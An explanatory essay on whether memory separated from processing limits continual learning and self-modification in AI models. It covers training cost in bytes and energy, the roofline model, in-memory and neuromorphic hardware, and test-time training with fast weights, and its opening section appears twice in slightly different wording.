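# Does hardware architecture limit continual learning and self-modification in AI systems?

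## What is the question, and which machines does it compare?

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. A training program sets the weights by starting from more or less random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good enough.

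The usual adjustment is a step of gradient descent:

W ← W − η∇L

W stands for the weights. L, the loss, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some set of examples. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.795. Training repeats this step a very large number of times, updating every weight at once.

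Most models finish training before anyone uses them. *Breaking the memory wall* (Roy, Kosta and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI hardware, describes how developers normally train a model in a data centre, often on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and then deploy it for inference, which means running it without changing it. Wearable sensors and smartwatches typically follow the same sequence, which *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) calls a train-then-deploy scenario. A model deployed this way can use new information from a user during a conversation, but its weights don't change.

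Nearly all of these models also run on computers that keep memory in one place and do arithmetic in another. This separation might explain why the models stay fixed, if it makes them hard to change. Whether it does depends on what "hard" means and which machine these computers are compared with.

### Learning during use

In continual learning, a system learns from a stream of experience while in use, without losing what it learned earlier. Guedes et al. also define it formally.

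## What is the question, and which machines does it compare?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output. A large set of stored numbers, called weights (or parameters), determines how it does this. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. A training program starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are good enough.

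The usual adjustment is a step of gradient descent:

W ← W − η∇L

W stands for the weights. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some set of examples. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.795. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

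Most models stop training before anyone uses them. *Breaking the memory wall* (Roy, Kosta and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI hardware, describes the normal sequence, in which developers train a model in a data centre, often on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and then deploy it for inference, which means running it without changing it. Wearable sensors and smartwatches typically follow the same sequence, which *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) calls a train-then-deploy scenario. A user can tell a frozen model something new, and the model can use it during that conversation, but its weights don't change.

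Nearly all of these models also run on computers that keep memory in one place and do arithmetic in another. The models could stay fixed because this layout makes changing them hard. Whether that is true depends on what "hard" means and which other machines these computers are compared with.

### Learning during use

Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience during use without losing earlier learning. Guedes and colleagues formally define the problem as training a network on a sequence of tasks T₁, T₂, …, each with its own distribution of examples. A single set of weights has to serve every task, so performance on T₁ must survive training on T₂. In the version closest to real use, each example arrives once, with no label identifying its task.

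The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. This happens because a gradient computed from new examples contains no information about the old ones, yet the update changes weights that earlier abilities depend on. Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling all the data together, which requires having all of it at hand.

For example, *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model must be updated for each new configuration and still predict well for older products, which stay in production. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible because the machines generate too much data.

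Researchers have three main kinds of remedy: adding capacity to the network for new material, restraining changes to the weights that matter most for old material, and storing some past examples to mix into the new training. According to Guedes and colleagues, the last method, rehearsal, has proved the most robust. It also needs a lot of memory, so the problem depends partly on hardware as well as algorithms.

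Self-modification is a wider term for a system changing its own weights or code, whether by its own choice or by a rule its designers built in. A network that applies a fixed update rule to itself after every input and a software agent that rewrites the program it runs on both count, even if they lose their old abilities.

### From the EDVAC to the GPU

The conventional computer descends from the 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann and described an electronic computer then being planned. Historians usually credit it with the idea of the "stored program". Haigh, Priestley and Rope argue in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that this phrase combines several ideas that later developed separately. One is that a program is a sequence of instructions in numbered memory locations, which the machine reads with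 the same mechanism it uses for data. Another is that memory is separate from control and arithmetic, operations happen one at a time, and every memory transfer passes through the central arithmetic unit.

Writable memory makes a computer's contents easy to change, but each change takes time and energy because data has to move between memory and the arithmetic unit. Both features come from the same report, and people who blame "the von Neumann architecture" for frozen models usually mean this movement of data.

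The layout was a way to save parts. ENIAC, the EDVAC's predecessor, used almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, which were bulky and unreliable. Each of its accumulators (units that held a number) had its own circuitry for addition, so ENIAC did some of its arithmetic where it stored the numbers. The 1945 design replaced these duplicate circuits with a single central adder. Machines built on that design needed roughly a fifth as many tubes.

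John Backus, the creator of the programming language Fortran, complained in *Function-level computing* (1982) that the whole contents of a large memory had to pass to the processor and back one word at a time. He called this connection the "von Neumann bottleneck". He was mostly concerned with its effect on programming languages, but he also described an alternative design by the computer scientist Gyula Mago, with as many as a million small cells, each containing a processor and a little memory.

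The industry widened the connection between memory and processor instead. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs. GPUs can do many of those multiplications at once, so researchers began moving network training from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs in 2012, according to Roy and colleagues. Current data-centre GPUs have high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, joined to it by a connection that carries far more than one word at a time. But the weights are still stored apart from the multipliers, so CPUs and GPUs both count as conventional computers in this comparison.

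### Machines that calculate where the weights are

*In-memory computing with emerging memory devices* (Mannocci, Farronato and colleagues, 2023) arranges the alternatives by how closely they integrate memory with processing. A near-memory design puts permanent storage for the weights on the same chip as the processor, so the weights still have to move, but over a shorter distance. A more integrated design does the calculation inside fast on-chip memory (SRAM). SRAM loses its contents without power, so the weights have to be loaded from elsewhere before the calculation can start. In the most integrated design, one array of permanent memory both holds the weights and does the multiplying.

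In that last type, the array is commonly a crossbar, a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The resistors are often memristors. Pulses change a memristor's electrical conductance, and the change persists, so each memristor can store a weight. The grid uses currents to multiply a vector by a matrix.

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain. They have many small cores, each with its own memory, that communicate through brief events called spikes. Intel's research chip Loihi is the best-known example. A core works only when spikes arrive, and because a spike is either present or absent, the core can add up weights without multiplying. Some neuromorphic chips are digital and some use memristors, so the category only partly overlaps with in-memory computing.

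Neuromorphic researchers often prefer local learning rules, which change a connection using only information available at that connection. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, the change depends on when the neurons on either side fired. Gradient descent is less convenient for neuromorphic chips because the gradient for a weight in an early layer depends on errors at the output, which have to be sent back through the network.

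### Why separate memory does not rule out learning

The simplest argument against a hardware limit is that conventional computers did the training. On a GPU, the weights are data in writable memory. To apply an update, the GPU reads a weight, subtracts a number and writes the result back. A frozen model's weights don't change because the program that serves it leaves out this step, and the same machine could run a program that includes it.

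Code is writable too. The EDVAC of the First Draft could end a loop or take a conditional branch only by altering its own instructions while running. Von Neumann limited what it could alter. One bit in each 32-bit word marked it as program or data, and a write to a program word could replace only its address field, so a program could change the address in an instruction but could not turn a subtraction into a jump. Later designs, including the one from von Neumann's group in Princeton, removed the restriction. As Haigh and colleagues note, programmers then came to regard self-modifying code as bad practice, and most high-level languages dropped it, though operating systems still depend on overwriting code in memory. So rules and habits have limited self-modification for most of the history of computing.

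Alan Turing's argument about universal machines also applies to learning rules that people designed for quite different machines. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered discrete-state machines, which move in jumps from one definite state to another. A table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input describes such a machine completely. A digital computer can store the table, or a program that generates its entries, and work out what the machine would do next. It can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine, "considerations of speed apart", provided it has enough storage and a suitable program. A local rule is easy to mimic. For each connection, the computer fetches the weight and the two firing times, calculates the change, and stores the new weight.

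Guedes and colleagues built a chip that does something close to this. It has a conventional processor core with added circuits for matrix arithmetic and learning, and it represents each class of object by the average of its examples' feature vectors. When a new example z arrives, the class average μ becomes (cμ + z)/(c + 1), where c is the number of earlier examples in that class. This rule needs no gradient and no information from any other class. It is as local as any rule in the neuromorphic literature, but it runs on a machine that moves data between memory and arithmetic units.

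A memristor can be treated as a discrete-state machine, even though its conductance can vary continuously and its behaviour is noisy. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, everything moves continuously. Differences in conductance smaller than the noise cannot store a weight reliably, so a simulation needs only finite precision and a source of random numbers. Tasnim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging ECRAM for Edge Continual Learning*, fabricated memory devices with 256 distinguishable levels, then evaluated a crossbar system based on them by simulating it in software. This evaluation makes sense only if a conventional computer can reproduce what such a crossbar learns.

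All of this settles less than it might seem to. Turing set speed aside on purpose, and a simulation that takes a year to reproduce a second of learning is no use to a robot. The argument does not mention energy, which decides what a battery-powered sensor can do. Nor does it mention wear, since Turing's machines can rewrite their memory forever and physical ones cannot. "Hardware limits learning" can therefore mean at least four different things:

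1. Hardware could make a kind of change impossible. Weights etched permanently into a chip would be an example. For a machine with writable memory and enough of it, Turing's argument removes this possibility for any computable rule.
2. It could make a change expensive in time or energy, so that learning is available but rarely worth the price.
3. It could favour large, infrequent updates over small, frequent ones. If fetching the weights costs the same whether the machine then processes one example or a thousand, it pays to save up examples, and a system that learns in nightly batches will be cheaper than one that learns from every event.
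4. It could wear out. Mannocci and colleagues list an endurance of 10⁵ to 10⁸ rewrites for resistive memory, a common material for crossbars. At one rewrite per second, a device at the bottom of that range lasts about 28 hours and one at the top a little over three years.

Wear is mostly a problem for in-memory computers, which are supposed to be better at learning. The working memory of a CPU or GPU has no comparable limit in practice. People who claim that in-memory computers suit continual learning need to weigh the reduced data movement against the wear, but they do not always mention both.

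### The two positions

Many researchers who work on memristors and neuromorphic chips think data movement hinders learning on devices. Roy and colleagues attribute most of the energy use and delay in computing systems to moving data between memory and processor. Tasnim and colleagues argue that continual learning requires many such transfers, and that in-memory computing could reduce the waste enough to make it feasible on small devices. In their simulation, learning with rehearsal on an in-memory system used 112 times less energy than on a consumer GPU and ran 34 times faster.

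Those factors are large, but the test favoured the crossbar. The network had about 100,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits. Tasnim and colleagues note that a GPU running such a small model spends much of its time launching each piece of work. The simulated system was also less accurate, at 84.2% against 90.9%. The general claim about memory traffic has much broader support than this one result, but it is less clear how far it applies to large models, or to learning as opposed to inference.

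The opposing view starts from models that already change on conventional machines. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its deployed model on its users' interactions and has described producing a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. On this view, memory separation can hardly be what keeps other models frozen, so the obstacle must be something else, most obviously the algorithms. The Bosch study fits this view. Feuerriegel compared learning methods and found that, without any new kind of chip, the continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data alone).

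Someone on the hardware side could answer that a five-hour cycle, which collects many interactions before each new version, is the kind of learning that suits conventional machines. That seems right, and it shows that the two sides are partly talking about different machines. One side has in mind a device that runs on a few milliwatts and receives a stream of sensor readings, and the other a data centre with a fast network and plenty of power.

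The device from Guedes and colleagues falls between them. During the day it updates its running averages, using an estimated 33.3 milliwatts. It runs gradient descent with rehearsal only at night, while plugged into a charger, with a memory budget of 5.5 megabytes. This split implies that full training needs too many resources to run on battery power, which supports the view that hardware limits continual learning. But much of that demand comes from storing and replaying old examples to prevent forgetting, and an in-memory chip of the same size would still need space to store them.

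Forgetting does not depend on the chip. Mishra and Suri (2023) argue for neuromorphic hardware in *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems*, but they say that a network with on-chip learning loses its old classes when it trains on new ones, just as other networks do. They call separately for weights that the chip can change in place and for an algorithm that is robust to forgetting. If moving data took no time or energy, each attempt to meet the second requirement would take less of both, but the requirement would be just as hard to meet. For a conventional machine, one can calculate the time and energy from the number of bytes an update has to move.

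## What does it cost to change a model's weights when memory is separate from processing?

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. The example here is a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its weights is a 16-bit (2-byte) number.

### One training step, in bytes

In the forward pass, the processor fetches the first layer's weights, multiplies them by the input, and feeds the results, called activations, to the next layer, and so on up to the output. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A program that only runs the model can discard most activations once the next layer has used them, but a training program has to keep them in memory for the backward pass.

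The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and works out how the loss depends on each weight. For the weight that connects input j of a layer to output i, the gradient entry for one token is

δᵢ × aⱼ

where aⱼ is the stored activation that came in at j, and δᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as output i rises. To get the δ values for the layer before, the processor has to fetch the weights again. This pass takes four operations per weight per token, which makes six for the whole step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the same rule to estimate that training Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

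The optimizer then applies the gradient. Plain gradient descent needs only the weight and its gradient entry, but most large models train with an optimizer called Adam, which also keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the update is

W ← W − η m / (√v + ε)

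where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size.

Adam keeps m and v as 32-bit numbers. It also needs a 32-bit "master" copy of each weight, because 16 bits are too coarse for small changes. Near 0.8, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. A thousand such updates, applied one at a time, would leave the weight unchanged instead of moving it by 0.1. This is a particular problem for a system that learns gradually.

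Training therefore takes 16 bytes per weight before counting any activations. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for Adam's two averages. Serving (running the model for users) takes 2 bytes, or fewer if the weights are compressed, so a machine that can run a model may not have enough memory to train it. According to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 takes up 3 GB but could not be trained on a 32 GB GPU with the standard software of the time. At 16 bytes per weight, training it takes 24 GB before activations.

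The same list gives the memory traffic. An Adam update reads the gradient, the master copy and both averages (14 bytes), then writes the master copy, the averages and a new 16-bit weight (another 14). The forward and backward passes each read the weight once, and the backward pass writes the gradient. Together these add 6 bytes. One update therefore moves 34 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for generating a token.

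### When the processor waits for memory

Whether those bytes matter depends on how much calculation goes with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte moved. The roofline model combines them into an upper limit on speed:

operations per second ≤ min(P, B × I)

P is the processor's peak arithmetic speed, B the bandwidth and I the arithmetic intensity. A graph of this limit against I slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof. It flattens at I = P/B, sometimes called the machine balance. A program with a lower I is memory-bound, so the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. If I is higher than P/B, the program is compute-bound and faster memory would not help.

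*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates a balance of 20 operations per byte for a small processor with 10¹² operations per second and 50 GB/s of bandwidth. GPUs need far more operations per byte. NVIDIA's H100 has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). That peak applies only when half the weights are zero and the processor can skip them. Otherwise, the peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the balance is close to 300.

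Text generation and the stages of a training step fall in very different places on this graph. Generating text for one user takes 2 operations per 2-byte weight, an intensity of 1, so it is deep in the memory-bound region. The forward and backward passes on a batch of n tokens take 6n operations and move 6 bytes per weight, so their intensity is n (ignoring the traffic from activations, which is small for large models and short texts). A few hundred tokens are enough to keep an H100 busy. The Adam update takes about a dozen operations per weight and moves 28 bytes, an intensity of roughly one half. A larger batch spreads this memory traffic over more tokens but doesn't raise the intensity, because the optimizer runs once per update however many tokens contributed to the gradient.

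*Compression Trinity* (2026) describes the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth as widening, which would make frequent updates more wasteful with each generation. The gap has widened over the long run, but not with every recent GPU. NVIDIA's figures for its new Rubin GPU work out at about 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Its memory bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, down from 22 TB/s in earlier specifications, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Even after the cut, Rubin can perform about 210 operations for each byte it moves, fewer than the H100.

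### The energy of fetching a number

Estimates of the energy used by memory access usually come from figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours* (Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl, 2026) compares them with figures for 7-nanometre chips from 2021. By Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 16-bit numbers took 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. A 16-bit weight accounts for a quarter of those 64 bits, so fetching it took roughly 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying it.

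By 2021 the multiplication took only 0.34 picojoules. Lee and Bruck (2026) point out in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* that the energy of logic fell about threefold over this period, while a fetch from ordinary memory stayed at around 1,300 picojoules. The stacked high-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs used less, at 250 to 450 picojoules per 64 bits. The often-quoted ratio of a thousand to one usually compares a 64-bit fetch from ordinary memory with one operation on a smaller number, so it overstates the relative energy of memory access for a GPU handling 16-bit weights.

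*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) builds a power model from measurements of real memory chips. In that model, reading from HBM4, the newest generation, takes 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit, or a little over 100 for a 16-bit weight. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher figure for the H100, 11.68 picojoules per bit, probably because it covers more of the path into the processor. It gives 0.52 picojoules for one arithmetic operation. On current hardware, fetching a weight therefore takes about 100 to 180 times as much energy as the two operations that use it, a multiplication and an addition.

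But a processor can use a weight many times after fetching it once. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) breaks down the energy that a B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, used to multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices. Each number in the matrices is used in 8,192 multiplications. Reads from off-chip memory took 3.8% of the energy, and all the data movement counted, including movement within the chip, took 17.9%. Roy and colleagues' statement that moving data uses most of the energy in computing holds for a GPU that learns from one token at a time, but not for this workload, which closely resembles training on large batches.

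### Updating a model with 8 billion weights

Serving a model the size of Llama 3 8B takes 16 GB of memory, plus about half a gigabyte of working data for a 4,000-token conversation, while its training states take 128 GB. The training states are too large for an H100, which has 80 GB, but fit on an H200, which has 141 GB.

Suppose the GPU has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. The bandwidth is about right for the B200's generation, since Lambda, a cloud company, lists Rubin's original 22 TB/s as about 2.7 times what the previous type of memory provides. The operation rate is close to the H100's peak, so it is a cautious estimate for a newer chip. If the chip does arithmetic faster than this, even more of its capacity goes unused during small updates.

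An Adam update moves 28 bytes for each of 8 billion weights, or 224 GB, which takes 28 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. Real programs don't quite reach peak bandwidth. Olgun and colleagues reached 94% of it on three H200s, and at that rate the update takes 30 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes move another 48 GB, which takes about 6 milliseconds. The processor can calculate while that data arrives, so the passes take as long as the slower of the transfer and the arithmetic. The arithmetic is 6 × 8 × 10⁹, or 4.8 × 10¹⁰, operations per token, which takes 0.05 milliseconds for one token and 48 milliseconds for a thousand.

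| Tokens per update | Forward and backward passes | Adam update | Total | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 ms | 30 ms | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| 1,000 | 48 ms | 30 ms | 78 ms | 0.08 ms |
| 100,000 | 4,800 ms | 30 ms | 4,830 ms | 0.05 ms |

A thousand tokens is about 750 words, the length of a short lesson. Updating the weights once per lesson takes less than a tenth of a second, and the arithmetic units are busy for more than half of that time. Updating after every token would take 36 seconds for the same lesson, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. It would also use far more energy, because each update uses about 15 joules to move data, regardless of how many tokens it covers. This estimate assumes 6.7 picojoules per bit and counts writes as if they were reads. The arithmetic uses 0.025 joules for one token and 25 for a thousand.

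Single-token updates are wasteful, but someone willing to dedicate a GPU to one learner could make them today. At 36 milliseconds each, the GPU could make about 28 updates per second, which is much faster than anyone speaks. Generating a token on the same machine takes about 2 milliseconds, so learning from each token as well would make the service many times slower and more expensive. A company like Cursor collects hours of interactions before each new version, so the optimizer's memory traffic is a negligible part of its costs.

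A pass on this machine takes the same 6 milliseconds for any number of tokens up to about 130, because the weights take that long to arrive. A program that learns from one new token could therefore rehearse more than a hundred old ones in the same update with almost no added time. Rehearsal protects against forgetting, and on a GPU it uses arithmetic capacity that small updates would otherwise waste. Designers of models that learn while reading their input make a related trade-off when they decide how many tokens to gather before each update.

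### Cheaper updates and what they give up

Some methods reduce the memory that training needs but leave the traffic unchanged or increase it. One stores only some activations and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This requires up to one extra forward pass, which raises the arithmetic from six operations per weight per token to as many as eight. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes another method, which keeps the master weights and Adam's averages in the CPU's memory and runs the optimizer there. The GPU then needs only 4 bytes per weight, or 32 GB in the example, but every gradient has to go to the CPU and every new weight has to come back over a connection much slower than the GPU's own memory. Overlapping these transfers with other calculations can hide some of the delay, but a single-token update has little other calculation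 to overlap them with.

Training only a few weights cuts both memory and traffic. Training 1% of the 8 billion weights, in the last layers, adds about 1 GB of training states, and the Adam update takes 0.3 milliseconds. The forward pass still reads the whole model, so a single-token update takes about 2.5 milliseconds, barely more than generating a token. If the trained layers are spread through the network, the backward pass must reach the earliest of them, and the update takes about 4.5 milliseconds. LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices attached to a frozen model, save memory and traffic in much the same way.

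Which weights are updated also affects how much data the GPU must fetch. GPUs fetch data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, enough for sixteen 16-bit weights, so updating a random 1% of the weights would touch about 15% of the blocks. Practical methods instead update whole layers or channels (each channel is a group of weights that produces one output feature).

Partial training reduces accuracy on new material. Zhang, Yang and Fan note in *Hyb-Learn* that freezing weights generally makes a network less accurate, especially when the frozen share is large. The loss depends on which weights stay trainable, and the best choice varies with the task. Kwon (2024), in *Efficient Continual Learning and On-Device Training for Mobile and IoT Devices*, tested this on a small image-recognition network by updating one layer at a time. Updating the first layer of each block usually raised accuracy most, but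 updating the second raised it most per weight and per operation. Kwon's method, TinyTrain, therefore chooses layers and channels for each task by weighing accuracy against memory and computation. Choosing channels this way consistently beat fixed rules, and its advantage grew as fewer channels were trained.

A more radical saving is to skip the backward pass. The program picks a random direction z, one random number for each weight, moves all the weights slightly along it and then slightly the other way, and measures the loss each time. This gives an estimate of the gradient:

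g = z × [L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the nudge. The program doesn't need to store activations, and it can regenerate z from a short seed instead of keeping it in memory. If it also doesn't use Adam's averages, training takes little more memory than serving.

The estimate is very noisy because two forward passes give only the slope of the loss along z, while a backward pass gives a separate slope for each of the 8 billion weights. In the worst case, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. Fine-tuning a trained model usually takes far fewer steps than that, apparently because only a few directions matter much by then, but it still takes many more than ordinary training. Each step also has to change every weight slightly and then restore it. If the program does this by rewriting the weights in memory, three rewrites and two forward passes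 move about 16 bytes per weight, roughly half as much as a full Adam step. Because it needs so many more steps, the method is a poor choice when the problem is memory traffic, but it makes sense when a device has too little memory for a backward pass.

### Phones and microcontrollers

A phone has less memory bandwidth, and even less computing power in proportion. On the small processor with 50 GB/s and 10¹² operations per second, a single-token update to the 8-billion-weight model would take over 5 seconds. The passes become compute-bound at only 20 tokens, so there is less reason to save up a large batch. A thousand-token update takes about 50 seconds, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic.

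Energy is a tighter limit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts phone memory's energy use at about 20 picojoules per bit, roughly three times the figure for HBM4. At that rate, one update to the 8-billion-weight model takes about 44 joules for memory traffic alone. A 15-watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for about 1,200 updates if the phone does nothing else. The battery could easily support learning from a few lessons a day, but not from every token.

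In practice the phone would run out of memory first, since no phone has 128 GB of working memory. A model with 100 million weights is more realistic. Its training states take up 1.6 GB, a thousand-token lesson takes about two-thirds of a second, and the memory traffic uses about half a joule. At that size, separate memory hardly limits learning on a phone. The smaller model would lack the abilities of the larger one, which the phone may well be able to run in compressed form but cannot train in full.

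Microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, have far less memory. One with a megabyte of working memory could hold Adam's training states for about 60,000 weights, leaving no room for activations. Kwon's LifeLearner system, which runs on a microcontroller with about this much memory, avoids most of this memory use by freezing the part of the network that extracts features from the input and storing it in compressed form. Only the classifier at the end keeps learning. For rehearsal, the device stores compressed activations from old examples instead of the examples themselves, so it doesn't have to run the examples through the frozen part again.

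Those stored activations are useful only while the frozen feature extractor stays unchanged, because a changed extractor would produce different ones. A device built this way can learn to recognise new classes of sound or image from features it already detects, but it can't learn to detect new features.

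## How does hardware shape models that learn while they read their input?

Some experimental language models change some of their weights as they read, which researchers call test-time training. The weights that change are called fast weights, and the rest, which stay fixed during use, are called slow weights.

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers keep a record of every token so far and read the whole record for each new one. The work per token therefore grows with the length of the text. A layer with fast weights instead has a memory of fixed size, so its work per token stays constant, but it has to compress the text to fit.

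### Storing text in weights

For each token, the slow weights produce three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. The key works as a label, the value is the content to store under that label, and the query is a label to look up. The layer contains a small network f_W, whose weights W are the fast weights. It first takes a step of gradient descent:

W ← W − η∇L(f_W(k), v)

The loss L measures how far the network's output for the key is from the value. The layer then applies the changed weights to the query and outputs f_W(q).

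In the simplest case the network is a single matrix, so f_W(k) = Wk, and the loss is the squared distance ‖Wk − v‖². Its gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ. If k has length 1 and η is ½, the new matrix turns k into

Wk − (Wk − v)kᵀk = v

One step stores the pair exactly, so a later query equal to k returns v. The step also shifts the output for any other key that overlaps with k, in proportion to the overlap, which is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale. NVIDIA's introduction to test-time training describes the same two operations, though NVIDIA's researchers dispute the common view that these operations amount to memorising pairs for later retrieval.

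Fast weights date from the 1980s. Most current designs descend from *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presented a layer of this kind that could replace attention in a language model. Training such a model involves two loops. The inner loop is the update above, which changes only W and runs whenever the model reads, including after deployment. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the slow weights and the starting value of W so that the inner updates help the model predict text.

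Sun and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The models' predictions kept improving with more context, up to 32,000 tokens, while the predictions of Mamba, a well-known design that also has a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000.

But the update was slow because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous token, so a GPU can't calculate the gradients in parallel. Sun and colleagues compromised by calculating gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same starting weights. In a model with 125 million weights, replacing one batch of 2,048 tokens with batches of 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35. Even smaller batches lowered perplexity further but took longer to run.

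### How many tokens a GPU needs

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, calculated why batches of 16 waste most of a GPU. Suppose the fast weights form an h × h matrix and the layer processes a chunk of b tokens. The multiplication takes 2h²b operations. With 16-bit numbers, the GPU has to move 2h² bytes for the weights, 2hb for the inputs and 2hb for the outputs. The number of operations per byte is therefore

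r = 2h²b / (2h² + 4hb) = b / (1 + 2b/h)

The roofline model compares this ratio, called arithmetic intensity, with a chip's balance, which Zhang and colleagues put at 290 operations per byte for an H100. The ratio can't exceed b, because the GPU uses each weight only once per token. It also can't exceed h/2, because inputs and outputs account for most of the traffic in a long chunk.

| Tokens per chunk | h = 64 | h = 768 | h = 4,096 |
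|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| 340 | 29 | 180 | 292 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 323 | 1,024 |

For a matrix 4,096 wide, a chunk of 16 tokens limits the H100 to about 5.5% of its peak speed, and the multiplication becomes compute-bound at about 340 tokens. A matrix 64 wide stays memory-bound however long the chunk is. Zhang and colleagues used the width in the middle column for a language model with 3 billion weights. At that width, the multiplication becomes compute-bound at about 1,200 tokens, which helps explain why they chose chunks of at least 2,048 tokens rather than a few hundred.

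Measurements match the calculation. Zhang and colleagues report that methods that updated every 16 to 64 tokens often used less than 5% of a GPU's capacity. Their own method, which updates after large chunks of tokens, used up to 70% of an A100's capacity with a few dozen lines of standard code.

Several earlier programs reduced the traffic without large chunks by keeping the fast weights, between updates, in the fast SRAM next to a GPU's arithmetic units. This makes a GPU behave a little more like a near-memory machine. But the SRAM is divided among many processing units, and passing data between them is slow, so each unit's share of the fast weights has to change more or less independently. That rules out large nonlinear networks. Separate memory had therefore been limiting how much of the model could change as well as how often. In earlier methods the fast weights amounted to 0.1% to 5%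 of a model's size, whereas large chunks allowed Zhang and colleagues to go up to 40%.

The extra memory slowed training only slightly. With 3-billion-weight models, the simplest large-chunk version processed 5,000 tokens per second on each A100. DeltaNet, which updates a matrix after every token, processed 5,100 with a memory one-eighteenth the size.

### What large chunks lose

A large-chunk layer adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a chunk. The sum is the same in any order, so the layer treats the chunk as an unordered set.

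The layer also learns with a delay. A model that predicts text must not see the tokens it is about to predict, so the layer applies the old weights to the whole chunk before updating them. The 2,000th token in a chunk therefore gets no information from the previous 1,999 through the fast weights.

Zhang and colleagues fix this with window attention, which is ordinary attention restricted to recent tokens. The window has to be at least as long as the chunk. With both set to 2,048, for example, token 5,000 can attend directly to everything from token 2,953 onwards, and the fast weights have already been updated on the first two chunks, up to token 4,096. Every earlier token is therefore covered by the window, the fast weights or both, and the computation attention needs per token no longer grows with the length of the text.

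The window gives the model access to recent text, but it doesn't make the fast weights learn from that text any sooner. Suppose the same key and value appear twice in a chunk. In the one-matrix example, a layer that updates after every token stores the pair the first time and changes nothing the second time, because there is no error left to correct. A layer that updates once per chunk calculates both gradients from the old weights and adds them, so it makes the correction twice and overshoots. Practical designs limit the overshoot by rescaling the weights after each update and learning a step size for each token.

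Zhang and colleagues compared memories of equal size to measure how much the small steps helped. On text, a simple chunked memory predicted less well than gated linear attention, which updates after every token. The chunked memory predicted better only when they gave it a larger, nonlinear network and a better optimizer. On sets of photographs of a scene, which have no natural order, the chunked memory did better even at equal size. Frequent updates therefore seem to help on text, and large chunks make up for losing them by making a bigger memory practical.

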